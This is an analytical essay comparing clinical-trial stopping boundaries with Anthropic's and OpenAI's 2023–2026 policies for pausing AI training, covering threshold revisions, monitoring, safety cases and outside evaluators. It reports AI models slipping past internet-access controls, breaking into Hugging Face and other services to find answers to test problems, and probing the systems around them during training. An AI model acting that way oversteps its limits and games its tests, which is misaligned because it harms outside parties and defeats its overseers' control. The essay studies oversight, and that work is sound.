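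A lower threshold would also have allowed for more error in the forecast. The rule Emerson usually recommends would have stopped the trials at the halfway point only if conditional power was below 1.5% in both. EMERGE's was 12% even with the pooled forecast, so the trials would have continued. With a lower threshold, however, more patients spend longer on drugs that do not work.

Other assumptions can fail too. In LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial that Ellenberg and Shaw describe, the committee recommended stopping when conditional power was about 10%, but the final analysis found that the drug significantly delayed the cancer's progression. In the interim data, each patient's own investigators had judged whether the cancer had grown. A central panel reviewed the cases for the final analysis, and its disagreements with the investigators, together with some extra follow-up, changed the result.

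## Anthropic's scaling policy: pause thresholds written by the developer

Biogen could have revised its futility rule while nobody at the company knew which treatment was doing better. A company training an AI model has no such period, because its engineers see every test result as it arrives. Even so, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been trying to set halting conditions in advance for longer than any other developer. It published its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. OpenAI has a similar document, the Preparedness Framework.

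### The 2023 version

The first version set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As its models gained more dangerous abilities, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready before going further. According to the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures.

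The policy required Anthropic to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. The three-month schedule covered improvements that need little computation, such as better tools and extra training for a finished model.

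The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer between the level at which a test raised an alarm and the level at which a model would be dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the alarm should go off at 10. In the worst case, testers find nothing at 9.9 units and test again at four times that, or about 40, so the alarm comes late but still well short of 60. With a threefold buffer, the alarm level would be 20, and a model that passed at 19.9 might not be tested again until almost 80, past the danger level.

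Anthropic's 2023 policy came closer to a trial's stopping boundary than any later version has. It specified when to evaluate models, how large a buffer to leave and what to do if the safeguards were not ready. It measured training progress by effective compute, much as Lan and DeMets's spending method measures a trial's progress by the number of deaths. But the buffer only works if someone can predict how abilities grow with effective compute.

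### What happened to the intervals and the pause

| Version | In force from | Testing interval | Commitment to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Yes |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | Yes |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | None; risk reports every three to six months | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |
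| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | None; risk reports as before | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic did not fully meet the first version's requirements. Its log of updates to the policy lists the shortfalls the company found after a year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company's methods could not predict it with confidence anyway. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

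Version 2.0 relaxed the requirements that had caused trouble, including the three-month limit, which Anthropic said had made its teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how abilities would grow. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. But Anthropic still promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

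Anthropic also concluded that it had set one threshold too low. It had planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. It now thought the level of ability it had chosen did not justify stronger safeguards, so it made that level a signal for further testing instead.

The two revisions in 2025 kept the promise about training. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. Version 2.2 no longer required the next level of security to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders.

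On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced its entire scaling policy. The employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, so the difficulty of assessing Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt it.

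Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, requires the company to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the threshold for AI-accelerated research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until it matches them.

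The company's stated reason was that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The four revisions since then have not restored the pause. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, request an external review of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and version 3.4 redefined the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

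### The research threshold that Anthropic met

AI that speeds up AI research could lead to all the other dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for this risk if it meets either of two tests, one of which is whether it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

For the second to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

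Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold instead. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

Anthropic reported the finding in the prospectus for its public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive drafts. In an amended draft, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next, filed on 10 November 2026, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement. A day before that filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet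 the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

A good reason to count expected progress is that by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is months old. The arrhythmia trial had a similar delay because clinics were slow to report deaths. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects or when.

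### What the policy required and what the company did

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The policy calls for ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and report on this work with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

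The two situations that require a delay probably did not apply either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so there was unlikely to be clear evidence that no competitor was close. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the policy, a similar finding could have stopped training if the safeguards for that threshold were not ready.

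In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps, mainly a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and better protection for the model's weights than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

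*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse detection software, and limited the internal use of one model while testing continued. After training a new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving capabilities. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of more than 60 days. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

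These steps go beyond what the policy required, but they do not resemble a trial that stops at a boundary, because Anthropic delayed the start of a run instead of halting one at a checkpoint. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving to the next stage of work on them. Outsiders would need to know the company's original training schedule to answer that.

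It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

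### How the threshold differs from a trial boundary

| | Trial boundary | Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The difference between randomised groups in a named outcome | The pace of overall AI progress, compared with an estimate of the pace without AI's help |
| Value that counts as crossing | A z-score, calculated by an agreed method | A doubling, with no agreed index or method |
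| Allowance for error | Built into the z-score | None specified |
| Who decides whether it has been crossed | A statistician calculates the score for an independent committee | Anthropic |
| Who can revise it | The sponsor, after review by the committee | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy |
| Revision after results are known | Undermines the trial's evidence | Allowed, if published |
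| Usual consequence of crossing | A recommendation to stop | More security, monitoring and reporting |

The missing allowance for error matters when a result is close. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The non-profit evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's report, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold. No method of measuring AI progress can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. A statistician would estimate the measurement's margin of error, then set the boundary according to how often the company would accept false alarms and missed accelerations.

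The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic has no control group and has to estimate how fast the same research would have gone without AI. Two careful analysts with the same test scores could disagree about whether the pace had doubled.

Anthropic has also changed this threshold repeatedly since introducing it in October 2024. It split the threshold in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. After internal discussion of the question, Anthropic decided in the July revision that the threshold would not be met if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes, because a steady overall trend gives little reason to expect further acceleration.

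That reasoning is sensible, and even with the narrower definition, the company found four months later that it had met the threshold. But the company could already see its own rate of progress when its staff changed the definition, so they lacked the protection that blinding gives a trial's planners. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each new version, which shows readers what changed but not whether the results influenced the change.

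Google DeepMind distinguishes more clearly between an early warning and a dangerous capability. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds on early-warning tests, to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. An alert threshold works like the early warning in the metoprolol trial, although Google chooses the tests, judges the results and can change the framework.

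### Do self-written thresholds give way under competition?

In February, as its models approached the more serious thresholds, Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless.

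In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had committed to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic employees had told one critic, who commented on the post on LessWrong, that the policy would change as they learned more, not that it depended on what competitors did. The critic argued that the company could have written down that the commitment was conditional if it had been so all along.

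Anthropic's other defence is that the early thresholds were guesses. This is convincing for the changes of 2024. Nobody had tested for these abilities at regular intervals before, and keeping every original number would have forced the company to strengthen its safeguards for an ability it no longer considered dangerous enough to require them. The defence also explains why Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer, but not why it dropped the pause in 2026. For that, the company cited competition, and by its own account the situation it feared had not yet occurred.

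Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the case against pausing alone with hypothetical numbers. In his example, advanced AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make things worse, even for someone who considers a 20% chance of disaster appalling.

The calculation assumes that competitors would carry on even if Anthropic paused. If a joint pause raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, pausing would be the better choice as long as the chance that it persuaded competitors to pause too was above 57%. The 80% and 60% are also the opinion of someone sympathetic to Anthropic's strategy, and a person who saw little difference between the leading developers would put the two figures much closer together.

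Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, challenges the premise that Anthropic needs to stay in the lead. He argues that by racing to build more powerful AI, the company encourages others to race as well. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, but he accepts that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead. If a pause made Anthropic lose its lead, its influence would therefore weaken but not end.

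The company's business plans make it harder to trust its judgement on this question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it must use AI to improve AI or lose to its rivals. The research threshold is supposed to provide warning of AI improving AI. A trial sponsor also hopes its drug will succeed, but it does not decide alone whether the results have crossed the boundary for harm.

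Mowshowitz also understood the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Within five weeks, Anthropic had announced a delay on its own. That weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from pausing alone, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halt in the original policy. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the law to block the training of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which would bind his competitors as well.

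## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI twice paused training that was already under way, in August and September 2026, whereas Anthropic's six-week delay postponed a run that had not begun. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet from environments that should have kept them offline. OpenAI had a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability before the August pause, and a written argument for why the training run was safe before the September pause.

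### The Preparedness Framework's rule for training

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post praised making development depend on test results "in a prespecified way", but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked that the framework set separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. A model can do damage inside the company's own systems long before the company decides to release it.

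The framework's highest level of danger is "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework requires OpenAI to slow the development of such a model until the right safeguards are in place.

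This is looser than a trial's stopping boundary. The definition includes no test score, and "slow" could mean anything from a short delay to a complete halt. OpenAI describes the framework as a guide for identifying progress and then planning a response. The company also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. But OpenAI applies that document to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases, so it does little to restrain training.

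### The July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Some of them got past the controls on their internet access and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. The models were largely looking for answers to test problems they could not solve. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

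OpenAI had earlier chances to stop them. In late May, one of its teams saw a model communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signs should have triggered a response sooner.

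Two employees had also warned top executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives told them that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation that the Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the research model. As the run went on, the model had tried more often to probe the systems around it, and severe cases of unauthorised communication had become more common. A monitoring committee looks for this kind of trend. OpenAI could have counted these attempts at each checkpoint and compared the rate with a limit set before the run, but it counted them only after the break-in.

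Investigators found the trend more easily because they had tuned their monitoring software to detect behaviour they already knew about. Still, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs, but not the tests in which the breach happened.

### The August pause

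Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet on its research computers. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. In July, OpenAI had disclosed an earlier pause in the internal use of a model designed for long tasks, which it imposed after other incidents while it rebuilt the model's safeguards. That pause affected staff use of the model but did not stop training.

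On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. It announced this the next day and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

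The framework required OpenAI to slow only its work on Astra. The company also cited the break-in and its rapid research progress as reasons for the wider slowdown, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. A threshold for hacking ability cannot cover every escape, because a less capable model can also get out of a badly secured environment.

OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure that the model met the Critical definition. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did, making it the first OpenAI model to do so, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, Astra's development would have continued under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. Trial committees follow the same reasoning when they stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would require to stop it for benefit.

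Some outsiders thought OpenAI should have applied the rule earlier. In July the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that on "a plain reading" the models in the break-in already seemed to be Critical. The models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer directly when Fortune asked about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The definition leaves room for disagreement, since it requires success against "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI decided what "many" meant, even though it would have had to slow down if the models qualified.

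OpenAI has not named the people who decided on the August pause. Its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the incident, and outside groups also investigated it. But the company presented the pause as its own decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that employees made the important choices throughout, including how soon to resume work with the same models after partial fixes. State attorneys general obtained commitments about this kind of decision when OpenAI restructured, so the campaign argues that the nonprofit body that kept control over safety must answer for what happened.

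The requirements for restarting varied. Individual pieces of work could resume once they met the new security standards, which included stronger isolation from the internet and from other systems. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to observe smaller training runs, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so nobody outside the company could judge whether a later model had improved enough for the run to go ahead.

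*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the related worry that OpenAI treats suppressing bad behaviour as though it were removing the model's tendency towards it. Better monitoring and stronger barriers would reduce the number of incidents even if that tendency remained, so a restart rule that counted only incidents could be met without any change in the model.

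OpenAI also introduced a rule for emergencies. Automated monitors check what models do during training and tests, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A clinical trial, by contrast, continues until the evidence against it is strong enough.

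### The September pause

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements took effect, a research model in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had intended it to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff took about five times as long to stop the run as the August rule allowed.

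After stopping that run, OpenAI paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It announced the pause on 25 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the whole pause as 20 September to 1 October. ChatGPT and the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models continued as usual, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

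This time OpenAI had written down its assumptions. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report: "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI also assumed in this one that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to gain access. Monitoring did detect the access, but the model should not have been able to reach the internet at all.

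Of everything that led to the two pauses, this failed assumption most resembles a crossed stopping boundary. Whether a model has reached the internet is a question of fact, whereas deciding whether Astra was Critical took expert judgement and weeks of testing. A single escape disproves an assumption of this kind, so there is no need to allow for chance. The failure also comes without warning, because nobody knows the assumption is wrong until the model has escaped.

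The safety case did not trigger the wider pause automatically. OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently decided" on the pause, but did not name who decided. The evidence was the monitoring alert and the record of the model's actions. The company considered the incident less serious than July's but paused more broadly. In early July, it had fixed the immediate security problem and resumed testing within days.

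Before restarting, OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to complete more red-teaming, in which people or AI models attack a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were more specific than "more evidence of alignment", but OpenAI decided for itself when it had met them. It published its account of the improvements, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended, so outsiders could comment on the evidence for restarting only after training had restarted.

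### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines for future training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

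*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for a run writes a case covering three kinds of protection: training the model to behave well, confining it, and monitoring it. Someone else then looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond.

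The case next goes to a group of senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for training are also accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes this in their performance reviews.

Two kinds of event should lead to a pause after training has begun. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time, the affected run should stop automatically. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on a safety case if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate that case. OpenAI had just done roughly this in September, but it had not published the rule beforehand.

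The automatic pause would not have helped on 20 September, because a person acknowledged the alert after three minutes. It helps when the monitor is asleep or away, but not when the monitor has seen the alert and is still working out what to do, or assumes that the automatic shutdown has worked. The August rule covers those cases better, because it requires staff to prove that an alert is false instead of just acknowledging it.

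Formally, the veto is stronger than any power a data monitoring committee has, since the committee can only advise. Its value depends on how independently the reviewers think. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them vetoes the run is 87.5%. If they all rely on the same briefing and share the same assumptions, it could be as low as 50%. Three independent reviewers would also block about 14% of sound cases if each would wrongly veto 5% of them.

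All three reviewers work for OpenAI, and two lead the research that the run is supposed to advance. The dissenting report is a useful counterweight because its author is explicitly assigned to find fault, but that author is also an employee. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that conduct considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for sudden dismissal. They denied being the source of a leak to the press and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly.

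That account comes from people in a dispute with their former employer, but an employee asked to write a dissenting report the following month would still have had reason to think about it. Members of a data monitoring committee may lose a fee if they annoy the sponsor, but they usually have their main jobs elsewhere.

The guidelines do give people outside the training team some access. The Safety and Security Committee can read the safety case, and auditors should be able to see enough to check it. OpenAI also promises to keep tamper-proof records of training and tests, and to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. In a clinical trial, records of this kind let a regulator reconstruct a committee's decisions.

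The guidelines have no counterpart to the statistical monitoring plan. Like a committee's charter, they specify who argues, who reviews and who can say no, but they do not specify a test result that would stop a run. A training team could write into its safety case that it will halt if, for example, the model tries to get around its restrictions in more than one task in 10,000, but the guidelines do not require such a threshold. Without one, each senior reviewer has to decide what is acceptable while the company waits for an answer.

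David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next more than a lack of rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

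The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). That reporting line at least keeps those leaders separate from the people running the training.

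### Stopping within 35 seconds

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. On 18 November, it set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

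| Incident or rule | Time before the alert | Time from alert to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, July | About 11 days after the models regained internet access | OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day |
| Rule announced in August | Target of 30 minutes | 30 minutes, unless staff establish a false alarm |
| Training run of 20 September | 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |
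| System described in November | Not specified | 35 seconds once someone gives the order |

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. In September most of the delay came before that, between the failure of the automatic shutdown and the moment someone stepped in, so a faster switch would have saved little time. The new automatic stop could remove nearly all of that delay if it works, which OpenAI can find out only by triggering it regularly in drills.

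A data monitoring committee has the slow job of noticing patterns that no single case reveals, and it never needs to act in seconds. The nearest equivalent to an emergency response in a trial is a doctor who takes a patient off a drug because of an alarming reaction, without waiting for the committee. OpenAI has built many tools for emergencies, but the rising rate of misbehaviour in the spring training run was the kind of slow pattern a committee looks for. A system that waits for a serious alert could miss it until the model did something drastic.

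### What a halt costs

Biogen could not resume its aducanumab trials when one of them later appeared to have succeeded, but a paused training run can continue from its latest checkpoint. If the September pause had been a false alarm, OpenAI would have lost about 11 days.

A company can still use paused days for other work. During the August pause, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and Altman said it had also shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. Some expensive chips probably still stood idle, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure.

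Safeguards that stay in place after a pause can delay training more than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If a reinforcement learning run would take 10 weeks and spends all its computing on having the model attempt tasks, monitoring would stretch it to 12 weeks on the same number of chips, the same delay as the August pause. The real delay would be shorter, because adjusting the weights also takes computing and does not need this kind of monitoring, but it would recur in every later run.

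The effect on competition is harder to estimate. OpenAI describes its pauses as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has used this argument to call for thresholds that all developers would share. The two pauses, of about two weeks each, show that a leading developer can stop briefly on its own initiative while its products stay on sale, but not that OpenAI could sustain a six-month pause.

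Because a short pause does little harm, a rule for pausing training can allow many false alarms. If a developer checked a run at ten checkpoints, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm that took two days to investigate, the expected total delay would be two days. A clinical trial with that false alarm rate would probably end early without good reason.

The comparison changes if the developer no longer trusts the checkpoint. OpenAI chose not to resume the run it had stopped on 20 September, although the run's scoring already penalised attempts to escape. Instead, it planned a new run with more alignment training. A checkpoint preserves everything the model has learned, including any tendency to get around restrictions. An earlier checkpoint might not have that tendency, but the developer would have to know when it began. In the run that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, the misbehaviour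 became more common over time, so there may have been no clear point to return to.

A developer that discovers such a problem in the eighth week and starts again loses eight weeks of training on top of the pause, rather than the two it would have lost if it had found the problem in the second week. False alarms cause little disruption in a training run, which is one reason to check often. Another is that frequent checks limit how much work the developer may have to throw away.

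A flawed model can also affect other models before anyone stops it. Developers use models to write training material and to grade newer models' answers, so its flaws may spread into work that looks unrelated. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's September guidelines ask developers to track every such use so that they can undo the effects. Returning to an earlier checkpoint cannot reverse what a model has done to someone else's computers. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in regardless of what OpenAI later did with the model responsible.

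## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff decided when to pause training in August and September 2026 and when to resume. Outsiders saw most of the evidence afterwards, if at all. On 12 September, between the two pauses, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies and see results that only the developer had seen before. A data monitoring committee also has privileged access to interim results, but it meets in closed session to keep the sponsor out. Embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises and see what the developer agrees to show them.

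### The pledges

Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic would start immediately, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

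Altman made a similar offer, promising evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). In its formal announcement ten days later, OpenAI named no partner and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. Its accompanying principles gave developers time to fix problems before an assessor published them and let developers request redactions (Constantin, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, 2026).

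Both companies had also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the Accord includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could probably meet the pledge, as described, by hiring someone to test its finished models from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its eventual programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord but falls short of the promise.

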